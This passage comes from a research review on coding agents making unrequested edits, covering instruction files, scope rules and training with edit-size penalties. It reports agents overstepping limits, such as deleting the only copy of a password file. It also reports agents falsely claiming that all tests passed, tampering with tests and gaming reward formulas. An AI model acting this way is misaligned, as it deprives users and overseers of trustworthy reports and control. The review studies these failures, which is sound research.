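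For each norm, RepoNorm records the rule, the code it applies to, the condition that triggers it and any exception. The table shows two of the paper's examples and an invented norm about scope, based on Google's tolerance for small cleanups.

| Norm | Rule | Scope | Condition | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Use the pytest tool | Files under `tests/` | Adding new tests | None |
| Jinja filters | Return the "undefined" value | Filters that select an item | The input is empty | None |
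| Invented scope norm | Put renames in a separate pull request | All code | Fixing a bug | Local variables in the faulty function |

The invented norm would settle the argument over renaming `t` in `total_due`, whereas two readers of "Avoid unrelated changes" could still disagree about what is unrelated.

### Following the norms can make a diff larger

He and colleagues tested RepoNorm on 121 programming tasks from six Python projects. In one task, Qwen 3.5 Flash had to add an option to Jinja's `groupby` filter. Without RepoNorm, it wrote the code, added tests and updated the function's documentation, and its patch passed all 171 functional checks. But Jinja's contribution guide also requires an entry in the changelog, the project's list of changes for its users. The task description didn't mention this requirement, and the agent left the entry out.

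Such omissions were common. The next table shows how often three models followed contribution norms, which cover matters such as tests, documentation and changelogs.

| Model | Without RepoNorm | With RepoNorm | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.82% | 49.19% | 45.44% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32.15% | 43.39% | 34.94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.28% | 33.28% | 31.64% |

The relative gains are large partly because the starting rates were low. Even with RepoNorm, all three models missed more than half of these norms on average. For comparison, He and colleagues tried ordinary generated documentation, which made little difference to compliance with contribution norms for two models and lowered it for the third. This suggests an agent benefits from having its obligations spelled out, rather than just from knowing more about the project.

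The models also solved 6 to 9 percentage points more tasks with RepoNorm, but those differences could be due to chance. Solutions that passed every test and followed every applicable norm remained rare. The best model produced one for 10 of the 121 tasks.

In a sample of 300 norms, 86% were correct in every detail. But the accepted norms fully covered only 35 of the 160 (22%) that the tasks called for. When an automated reviewer accepted more candidates, coverage rose to 53% and precision fell to 75%. Reading the norms also increased the agents' token use while coding by about a third.

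None of the 11 categories of norm in the test concerns the size of a diff or unrelated edits. Six cover what a contribution should include and how its code should be written, such as tests, changelog entries and formatting. The other five cover how the code behaves and fits with other software, such as its public interfaces and the packages it depends on. Most of the contribution norms require the agent to write something extra. Following Jinja's changelog rule makes the diff larger, which is justified because an auditor would label the entry as supporting the change. But an agent that added the entry and also renamed variables throughout the file would still get full marks for the changelog.

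The test therefore shows that written norms help agents add what a project's developers expect, but not that they help agents leave things out. RepoNorm could probably extract a written scope rule such as Icechunk's. An unwritten rule would be harder to find, because RepoNorm infers conventions from the current source code. That code shows how a project handles empty lists, but not whether its developers put cleanups in separate commits. The evidence for that is in the Git history, which RepoNorm consults only about norms it has already proposed.

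### How well agents follow instruction files

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether instruction files help agents solve tasks. Four agents attempted 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files, and 300 tasks from older projects that had none. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and files generated by a model lowered it slightly. Neither effect was statistically significant, but the generated files raised costs by more than 20%.

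The agents weren't ignoring the files. They used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it wasn't mentioned. They also ran more tests, and read and wrote more files. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that an agent wouldn't find elsewhere in the project, such as unusual conventions.

A rule about scope could be worth including even if it never helps an agent solve a task, because its purpose is to make the solution easier to review. The study measured success and cost, so it can't show whether such a rule works. But the extra writing is a reason to check, since a long file of good advice might lead to larger diffs.

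Agents seem to follow instructions less reliably in real projects. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) used programs to check 2,053 instructions from projects' files against the commits that agents made while those files were in effect. Across the relevant commits, agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%.

These figures are rough because only 71% of a sample of 94 checking programs correctly tested their instruction, and the typical instruction had three relevant commits. The programs also received whole files from before and after each commit, without a line-by-line diff. Voria and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the check for any rule about what an agent added or removed, which includes most rules about scope.

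### Rules that ask an agent to hold back

Agents may follow instructions to do something more easily than instructions to refrain. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on issues from projects with rules about AI. Some rules required an extra step, such as disclosing that an AI had helped. Others required restraint, and the strictest banned AI contributions.

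When the researchers left each project as it was, the agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in only 12 of 347 runs, not counting rules in files that load automatically. When the researchers copied the rule into AGENTS.md, where the agents would see it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed its involvement in 77% of runs, up from 37%. But three of the agents never declined the work even when the file quoted a ban, and GPT-5.5 declined in only 3 of 30 runs.

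This result is less discouraging for scope discipline than it looks. Scope discipline also requires restraint, but an agent can leave out a rename and still fix the bug, whereas it can obey a ban on AI contributions only by abandoning the user's task. Zhu and colleagues' experiment is closer to the rename case, and the models in it did hold back when asked.

Instructions can also conflict with each other. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four agents a one-page rules file and some small programming projects. The file told them to do exactly what the task asked, but also to add idempotency keys, which the tasks hadn't asked for. These keys are labels that let a service recognize a repeated request and avoid, for example, taking a payment twice.

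Three of the agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests moved by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex CLI, running the GPT-6.1 Sol model, followed the rule about keys, and its score fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. The tests it had written itself did pass, but fewer than half of the hidden tests did.

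The result shows that an agent can follow a specific instruction to add something instead of a general instruction about scope, even when both are in the same short file. It doesn't show how often Codex would do this, because Dhuri hadn't planned the conflict and ran each combination only once. The 11 steps also came from only four projects, where an early decision carried over into later steps.

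*ContextCov* (2026) distinguishes between agents breaking clear rules and rules being too vague to enforce. It turns the clear rules into automatic checks. A program could check "Don't edit files in this folder", but not "Make no unrelated changes", because identifying unrelated changes requires knowing what the task required.

### Limits that agents infer and limits they are told

Users who ask for a bug fix seldom list everything the agent should leave alone. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much agents rely on such a list. Its benchmark, OverEager-Gen, gives an agent a harmless request and records whether the agent does anything the user hadn't authorized.

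In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of a live system's passwords. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

The researchers prepared two versions of 76 scenarios, identical except that one included a section stating what the user had consented to. The table shows how often Claude Code went out of scope with three models.

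| Model in Claude Code | Consent stated | Consent not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The paper's headline result for Claude Code, a change from 0.0% to 17.1%, comes from running the tool with GLM-4.6 rather than one of Anthropic's own models. With the same tool and model, stating the limits made a much smaller difference, only 2.6 percentage points, in a broader set of scenarios where the wording, the files and other details also varied.

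The tool affected the rate more than the wording did. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 27.7% in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, another coding agent. Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to the tools' permission rules. OpenHands stops to ask before continuing, while they ran Claude Code with its permission checks off.

The paper argues that an agent which reads an explicit statement of its limits stops inferring them and simply matches its actions to the text. That may be right, but the statement also supplied information the agent otherwise had to guess, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A person new to the project would probably make fewer mistakes with that information too.

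A partial list of limits could help show whether an agent is matching the text of its instructions or inferring a broader limit. Suppose the instructions for the `total_due` fix forbid renames but don't mention input checks. If the agent then makes fewer renames but adds just as many checks, it is probably matching the text. If both become rarer, it has inferred a broader limit from one example. Zhu and colleagues' sentence named no particular kind of edit and still reduced excess editing in every setting, so models can evidently apply a stated general limit. Their results are weaker evidence on whether a model would infer the limit from the task alone, and the amount of over-editing by default suggests that many don't.

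The percentages in the table also don't measure over-editing. The out-of-scope actions include deleting files, reading credentials and changing settings, and some never appear in a diff. Some may also be impossible to reverse, such as deleting a password file, whereas an author can undo a rename if a reviewer asks.

### A short instruction on scope

The evidence supports a short set of instructions, some parts more strongly than others. A project could put the following in its instruction file:

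1. "Fix what the task describes, and keep as much of the original code as possible." The second half is the wording that reduced excess editing in all 50 of Zhu and colleagues' settings.
2. "Don't rename, reformat or rewrite working code, or add checks or features, unless the task needs it." These are common forms of over-editing, and *PreciseCoder* forbids some of them in its own prompt. No published experiment appears to test whether naming them works better than the general sentence alone.
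3. "Include a test and a changelog entry with every bug fix." Each project should substitute its own requirements. The RepoNorm results show that agents often omit such items unless somebody spells them out, and an instruction to change little could make the omissions worse.
4. "If a general rule in this file would add behaviour the task doesn't ask for, leave it out and mention it." This addresses the conflict that cost Codex a third of its score in Dhuri's test.
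5. "Reproduce the problem first. If it no longer occurs, change no code and report that." On FixedBench, a similar instruction reduced unnecessary edits but made agents more likely to leave a failed fix in place, so a project might omit this line if its bug reports are usually current.
6. "If you notice another problem, describe it instead of fixing it." Agents on FixedBench often repaired similar faults that nobody had reported. After the failed Astropy patch, *Adversarial Review* suggests making scope discipline explicit in future versions of its system. A team that shares Fowler's view of cleanup would want a looser rule.
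7. "Ask before deleting files or changing settings that the task doesn't mention." Qu and colleagues found that stating limits reduced such actions, but permission checks in the tool are a stronger safeguard.

These lines belong in a file that the agent loads automatically, since agents rarely look for a project's rules. They will still be a small part of what the model reads. According to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a coding agent's built-in instructions and tool descriptions can exceed 120,000 characters, and new releases sometimes change the instructions on coding style. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reviewed common advice on where to put an instruction and how long the file should be, and found little support for it from controlled tests. The file also needs upkeep, because agents may follow an outdated instruction even when the code contradicts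 it, a problem that *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) examines.

Nobody has tested these seven lines together, and they could interact badly. A project can check by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without the lines. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) uses this design to test whether describing the role of each file changes which files an agent edits. To test a scope instruction, the project should count unrelated edits, missing tests and changelog entries, and unsolved tasks, because an agent can make fewer unrelated edits by leaving out needed tests and changelog entries or by leaving more tasks unsolved.

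## Training an agent with a penalty on unnecessary edits

An instruction to keep the original code works only when somebody includes it, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiment it removed only about a third of the excess editing. Training could make small edits a model's default, but training for correctness alone can make its edits larger. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder to repair faulty code in Verilog, a language for designing chips, with a reward that depended only on whether the repair worked. The share of working repairs rose from 57% to 68%, but the share that worked and changed no more lines than the reference fix fell from 37% to 8%.

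Under such a reward, the model isn't penalized for rewriting half the program, and doing so gives it another chance of reaching a correct answer. The obvious remedy is to penalize unnecessary edits.

### Four training methods on the same damaged programs

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, on 4,141 programs, each with one to ten automatically inserted faults. They then tested it on 400 other programs, once with the 14 types of fault used in training and once with 20 new types, such as swapping `min` with `max` or `break` with `continue`.

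They compared four methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning on the known smallest fixes.
- Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own repairs. The model wrote eight for each program, and the researchers kept the three smallest that passed the tests.
- Preference training (DPO), with the smallest working repair marked as better than the largest.
- Reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each program and a reward for passing the tests with a small edit.

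The last column of the table gives the score on LiveCodeBench, a general test of programming. The untrained model scored 32.6%.

| Method | Familiar faults repaired | Excess edit distance | Unfamiliar faults repaired | Excess edit distance | General coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on smallest fixes | 93.2% | 0.002 | 45.8% | -0.008 | 17.7% |
| Fine-tuning on own repairs | 78.2% | 0.100 | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
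| DPO | 75.2% | 0.021 | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 0.046 | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Fine-tuning on the smallest fixes gave excellent results only on the kinds of fault the model was trained on. The model had apparently learned to recognize and undo those 14 kinds of damage, which is little help with others. It also lost nearly half of its general coding score. Its edits on unfamiliar faults were tiny, but that doesn't make up for the failures, because excess editing was measured only on repairs that worked.

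DPO repaired about as many unfamiliar faults as reinforcement learning did, but its excess editing rose from 0.021 on familiar faults to 0.092 on unfamiliar ones. Reinforcement learning was the only method that kept edits small on unfamiliar faults without any loss of general ability.

One explanation is that reinforcement learning makes some of the model's own attempts more likely and others less likely, without showing it an answer, so the model can keep its existing way of finding bugs while changing how much it rewrites. Fine-tuning on the model's own repairs also kept performance on unfamiliar faults high, which fits this explanation. This fine-tuning may have done less to reduce unnecessary edits because it never shows the model a bad example, and because the smallest of eight repairs may still be large.

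The training programs often contained many more faults than the test programs, so Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with one fault per program. The untrained model repaired 74.5% of programs with an excess of 0.089, and after reinforcement learning it repaired 75.3% with an excess of 0.024. DPO produced even smaller edits (an excess of 0.013) but repaired only 64.0%, and fine-tuning on the smallest fixes again did badly, repairing 39.0%. Limiting reinforcement learning to eight attempts per program, the same number as the two methods that used the model's own repairs, barely changed its results.

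### When a working fix scores below a broken one

For a repair that passes the tests, the reward is

r = 0.1 - E

where E is the excess edit distance. A repair that fails the tests gets -0.2, whatever its size. For working repairs with four different excesses, this gives:

E = 0: r = 0.10

E = 0.05: r = 0.05

E = 0.3: r = -0.20

E = 0.4: r = -0.30

At an excess of 0.3, a working fix scores the same as a broken one, and above that it scores lower. The versions of the `total_due` fix show how easily a repair to a short function can exceed this threshold.

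| Attempt | Passes | Excess edit distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line fix | Yes | 0 | 0.10 |
| Fix and rename | Yes | 0.14 | -0.04 |
| Function returned unchanged | No | Not used | -0.20 |
| Fix and input check | Yes | 0.32 | -0.22 |
| Long version with all three extras | Yes | 0.42 | -0.32 |
| `return sum(amounts[:count])` | Yes | 0.76 | -0.66 |

A model would score better by returning the faulty function untouched than by fixing it with `sum`. The cutoff also depends on the function's length. About ten unneeded tokens are enough to cross it in `total_due`, but it would take about 90 in a function ten times as long.

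Whether this does any harm depends on the model's other attempts, because this kind of reinforcement learning compares each attempt with the average for the same program. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts fix the bug with an excess of 0.4 and the other four fail. The average reward is -0.275, and training makes the four failures more likely and the 12 working fixes less likely. If one of those 12 had been the smallest fix instead, the average would be -0.25. The smallest fix would score 0.35 above that average and the failures only 0.05 above it, so training would mostly reinforce the smallest fix.

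The ordering is therefore fairly harmless when the model can already find the small fix some of the time, as it usually can with a planted fault of one or two tokens. It is harmful on hard bugs, where the model's only working repairs are large and training could teach it to submit something small and wrong. It is also harmful when the reference fix is one of several good ones.

Changing the reward for failure to -1 would rank every working fix above every broken one, because the excess can't exceed 1 and a working fix therefore never scores below -0.9. Zhu and colleagues don't report trying this. Even so, the full reward didn't make their model less accurate. The model repaired 78.2% of the unfamiliar faults with an excess of 0.050, compared with 73.5% and 0.189 when it was rewarded for correctness alone.

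Zhu and colleagues also tried rewarding small edits without checking correctness, which still gave 77.5% and 0.070. This would be surprising on real bugs, where the smallest edit is no edit. They attribute it to how they built the data, in which a correct repair is nearly always small. Adding a penalty for cognitive complexity raised the excess to 0.151, probably because the complexity score is too coarse for such small repairs.

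### A preference more than a skill

Training usually adjusts all of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. With a low-rank adapter, the original weights stay fixed and training adjusts only a small set of additional ones. How many are added depends on a setting called the rank. Zhu and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning with adapters of different ranks.

| Adapter rank | Unfamiliar faults repaired | Excess edit distance |
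|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.8% | 0.166 |
| 8 | 77.5% | 0.112 |
| 16 | 80.5% | 0.087 |
| 32 | 79.5% | 0.065 |
| 64 | 79.7% | 0.051 |
| All weights trained | 78.2% | 0.050 |

The rank-64 adapter matched full training and left the general coding score unchanged. Zhu and colleagues conclude that minimal editing is largely a preference the model can learn without acquiring a new coding skill. The effect of adding a single sentence to the prompt also supports this conclusion. A company with an existing coding model could therefore add or remove the adapter without retraining the rest of the model.

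The approach also worked on larger Qwen3 models, up to 14 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues ran a harder test on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects, with models that had trained only on Python. They used only bugs confined to one method (a function that belongs to a class).

| Model | Bugs fixed | Tokens edited | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 7.4% | 51.9 | 0.114 |
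| 4B, trained | 7.0% | 35.3 | 0.060 |
| 14B, untrained | 14.9% | 40.3 | 0.105 |
| 14B, trained | 14.5% | 34.5 | 0.074 |

The models still made smaller edits in another language and on bugs written by people, and their pass rates barely changed. But they fixed so few bugs that these results cover only the easiest ones. They provide little evidence of how the penalty would affect an agent that can fix most of the bugs it is given.

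### Keeping correctness first

Ke and colleagues designed a reward that can't rank a broken repair above a working one. A failed repair gets 0, and a working one gets

r = 1 - β × P

P lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the edit is large compared with the model's other working repairs of the same program. β, the largest possible deduction, was 0.05 in the best run, so every working repair scored at least 0.95. The penalty applied only when at least 80% of the attempts at a program worked.

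When every attempt in a group works, even a deduction of 0.05 decides which attempts training favours. The rewards then differ only because of edit size, and standard versions of this training method divide rewards by how much they vary within the group, which magnifies small differences.

With this reward, the Verilog model produced working repairs 68.7% of the time, and working repairs no larger than the reference fix 68.1% of the time. In Python, the figures were 91.2% and 81.6%, compared with 89.8% and 47.4% after training for correctness alone. Raising β to 0.25 lowered the Python figures to 88.8% and 77.9%. Removing the 80% threshold had little effect (90.7% and 81.7%), presumably because the reward already puts correctness first. This gives little support to Ke and colleagues' argument that the threshold matters because penalizing every group could make the model neglect correctness.

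This reward is also practical because it needs no reference fix, which most real bugs lack. A computer can always compare 16 attempts with one another. But the comparison is only relative, so if all 16 attempts add the same input check, none of them is penalized for it. The reward also penalizes a thorough repair if a superficial one passes the tests with fewer lines.

Training made the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model's attempts somewhat less varied. Its success rate on a single try at each Python bug rose from 54% to 79%, but the share of bugs it fixed at least once in ten tries fell from 86% to 81%.

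### Changing the training examples or their weights

AdaPatcher, a system described in *Less is More* (2025), uses two models. One marks suspected faulty lines, and the other rewrites them after preference training that favours small modifications. Zhu and colleagues tested the same kind of preference training on their own data, without the first model. The resulting model repaired 71.8% of unfamiliar faults with an excess of 0.064, somewhat worse than reinforcement learning on both measures.

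*PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) modifies supervised fine-tuning to more strongly encourage the model to copy code that the fix leaves unchanged. It aligns each faulty program with its fix and finds the tokens they share. During training, a mistake on a shared token counts twice as much as a mistake on a changed one. Training starts with small edits and moves on to large ones. The model also learns to predict the faulty program itself, which ordinary fine-tuning leaves out.

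The table compares several methods applied to DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Defects4J.

| Method | Bugs fixed at first attempt | Average characters edited | Patch lines already in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.8% | 142.9 | 70.7% |
| Prompt asking for the minimal change | 8.3% | 148.6 | 72.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.1% | 93.5 | 70.6% |
| AdaPatcher | 5.9% | 112.4 | 79.3% |
| PAFT | 10.1% | 80.7 | 76.3% |

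PAFT did best on both correctness and edit size, although AdaPatcher kept more of the original lines. Each average covers only the bugs that the method fixed, so the methods aren't compared on identical bugs. The extra weight on shared tokens clearly helped, since the same recipe without it fixed 8.3% of bugs and edited 111.2 characters on average. Increasing the weight so that shared tokens counted four times lowered the success rate to 8.2% and raised the average edit to 106.9 characters, perhaps because the model then learned too little about the changes.

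These results complicate the case against supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues trained their model on 1,535 varied fixes to programming exercises, and it got better at fixing real bugs in the Java projects. The collapse in Zhu and colleagues' experiment may therefore be due as much to its 14 mechanical fault types as to the training method. But Zhu and colleagues measured general coding ability and found a large loss, while the reported results for PAFT cover only repair.

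### Penalties on changes from real projects

Most of this work uses short programs with one obvious fault. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary development in *CROCODIL*, which takes its tasks from merged pull requests to Rust projects. They gave the model one function at a time, along with the pull request's description and the rest of its diff, and asked for the matching change. They had another model rewrite each function beforehand, because they suspected that models over-edit code in an unfamiliar style. The four open models they tested did make smaller edits to their own code than to other models' code in 14 of 16 comparisons, though only seven of the differences were statistically significant.

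Their reward multiplies a score for correctness by a score for size:

size score = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × model's edit / developer's edit)

Each edit's size is roughly the number of changed characters times the number of changed lines. An edit as large as the developer's scores 0.75. The correctness score gives 0.2 if the code compiles, up to 0.4 for tests that passed before the edit, and up to 0.4 for tests that the edit should make pass.

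After training on only 355 tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 made edits about half as large as before. It also passed all the tests more often on code by each of the other four models. Its success rate rose from 12% to 21% on code by Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, for example, but fell from 24% to 20% on code in its own style. A strict prompt listing everything to leave alone didn't reliably reduce the edits.

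But the trained model returned the function unchanged in about 20% of tasks. Zhong and colleagues think it became more likely to do nothing when it couldn't find a way to make the change. The reward formula may explain why. An unchanged function that still compiles and passes the tests it passed before gets 0.6 for correctness and almost 1 for size, for an overall score of about 0.6. A completely correct edit scores 0.75 if it is the same size as the developer's, but only 0.6 if it is about 42% larger in both characters and lines. Any correct edit larger than that scores less than leaving the function unchanged.

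The trained model also made too few edits when a task required the same small change in several places. In one pull request, the task was to rename an error type from `LexError` to `Reject`. The untrained model made the replacement, while the trained one kept the old type and changed something else, which is the opposite of what teaching scope discipline is meant to achieve.

In *BoostAPR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) included a size penalty when training on whole repositories. They ran each candidate patch, scored it on whether it applied and how many tests it passed, and subtracted an amount that grew with the size of the diff, up to a fixed limit. They then trained a reward model to predict these scores. The final system solved 40.7% of SWE-bench Verified, 22.9 percentage points more than the model they started with. This shows that a size penalty can be part of a successful repository-scale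 system, but it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed or whether it made the patches tidier.

This design would be a poor way to train an agent to stay within scope, for two reasons. The reward model's input is the diff without the issue, so its score can't reflect whether anyone asked for a rename. A second model divides the reward among a patch's edited lines, and it is trained as if every edit in a passing patch were good. If the long version of the `total_due` fix passed, the input check would count as a good edit along with the corrected loop.

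### What companies report about rewards

GitHub ran an experiment with the opposite aim, to make Copilot suggest several edits at once more often. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), its developers added a bonus for responses with more than one edit and compared nine models trained with the bonus against nine trained without it. The median number of edits rose from 1.33 to 1.41, but users' median acceptance rate in the offline evaluation fell, and more of the edits were invalid. The developers attributed this to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward's designers wanted, and their results favoured dropping the bonus. A penalty on the number of edits could lead to similar reward hacking in the opposite direction.

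The Qwen Team found more serious reward hacking when it trained agents on whether their patches passed tests. Some agents looked up the original fix online or tampered with the tests. *The Verification Horizon* reports that filtering out badly specified tasks and monitoring the agents' behaviour cut the share of tasks solved by cheating from 28.6% to 0.6%, while honest solutions rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves. Its experiments concerned cheating rather than unrequested edits, but a formula based on edit distance is also a fixed reward, so the same conclusion may apply.

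### Why the smallest diff can be the wrong one

Edit distance agrees well with people's preferences in the studies that have checked. Zhu and colleagues compared it with the preferences of three developers, and Yang and colleagues had three annotators compare pairs of working patches for 50 Java bugs. Yang's annotators usually preferred the patch with fewer changed characters, even where another measure of size favoured the other patch. However, their instructions were to avoid unnecessary modifications, which made this result more likely. Both studies also used bugs with local fixes, where a smaller edit is usually better.

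Elsewhere, a penalty on size can teach habits that reviewers dislike:

- **Duplicated code.** Suppose `total_due` and `total_paid` both need to skip cancelled invoices. Pasting the same two lines into each function makes a smaller diff than moving the check into a shared function, but somebody then has to maintain two copies.
- **Patched symptoms.** A size penalty would have rewarded the small special-case patches that DataFusion's maintainers refused, provided they passed the tests.
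- **Missing tests.** Tests made up most of the extra edits that Goel and colleagues found in agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified, so an agent penalized on the whole patch could easily shrink it by writing none.
- **Unmeasured edits.** Zhu and colleagues' distance ignores formatting and comments, so a model trained on it could reformat every line it touched at no cost.

Excluding test files from the penalty solves the third problem, and counting formatting changes solves the fourth. The first two are harder to solve because the better patch is larger in those cases.

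### Scoring unneeded blocks instead of size

One alternative is to penalize only the blocks of a patch that the tests don't need, so a necessary change of 400 lines would incur no penalty. Goel and colleagues checked how well their undo-and-retest method finds code the developers probably wouldn't have written, which they defined as blocks outside every function that the developers' own fix touched. Given one such block and one other block, the method would rank them correctly about 72% of the time. Ranking by size would be correct 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

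The number of extra test runs looks manageable for bug fixes. Patches on SWE-bench Verified averaged about 2.2 blocks of code, so 16 attempts at a task would need roughly 35 extra runs. Long tasks would need more, because their patches have several times as many blocks.

An agent could game this score too. It could protect an unrelated edit by putting it in the same block as the fix, or by spreading a rename through a file so that undoing one part breaks the program. The tests also miss some useful code, so penalizing every apparently unneeded block would teach an agent to skip cases that the tests don't cover.

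Goel and colleagues recommend a gentler use of the same idea: removing unneeded blocks from successful patches before using them for supervised fine-tuning. They have some evidence that training is the right place to intervene. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while making the fix itself, and only 4% was left over from debugging. Stopping agents as soon as their own tests passed hardly helped, because most of the unneeded code was already there. A person or a second check would still have to make sure useful blocks are kept, and nobody has yet reported training an agent on patches cleaned this way.

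### Adding a judge that has learned from reviewers

A judge that reads the issue along with the patch could, in principle, tell a requested rename from an unrequested one. It could label each edit as required, supporting or unrelated, and the reward could deduct a little for each unrelated edit. As in Ke and colleagues' design, the total deduction should be small enough that a working fix always scores higher than a broken one. A separate deduction for a missing test or changelog entry would stop the agent from earning points by leaving out work the project expects.

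For `total_due`, such a reward would deduct little or nothing from the `sum` version, because all of it serves the fix. It would penalize the input check, even though the check is only two lines. Whether it penalized the rename would depend on the project, as it does when reviewers judge one.

The judge is the weak point. Reviewers' explicit objections to scope are scarce, so the judge would have few good examples to learn from, and *The Verification Horizon* warns that a model under training can learn to exploit judges of this kind. For instance, an agent might learn that the judge accepts any edit whose comment mentions the bug. Keeping a modest size penalty alongside the judge would limit the gain from such a trick, because every extra line would still reduce the agent's reward.

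No published experiment appears to have trained an agent with this combination. A first trial could compare three versions of the same agent, trained with the size penalty, the judge, or both. Maintainers would label the edits in each patch without knowing which version wrote it. The trial should include tasks that need a wide rename, a shared function, or no change at all, because an agent that has only learned to make small diffs would fail the first two and pass the third.
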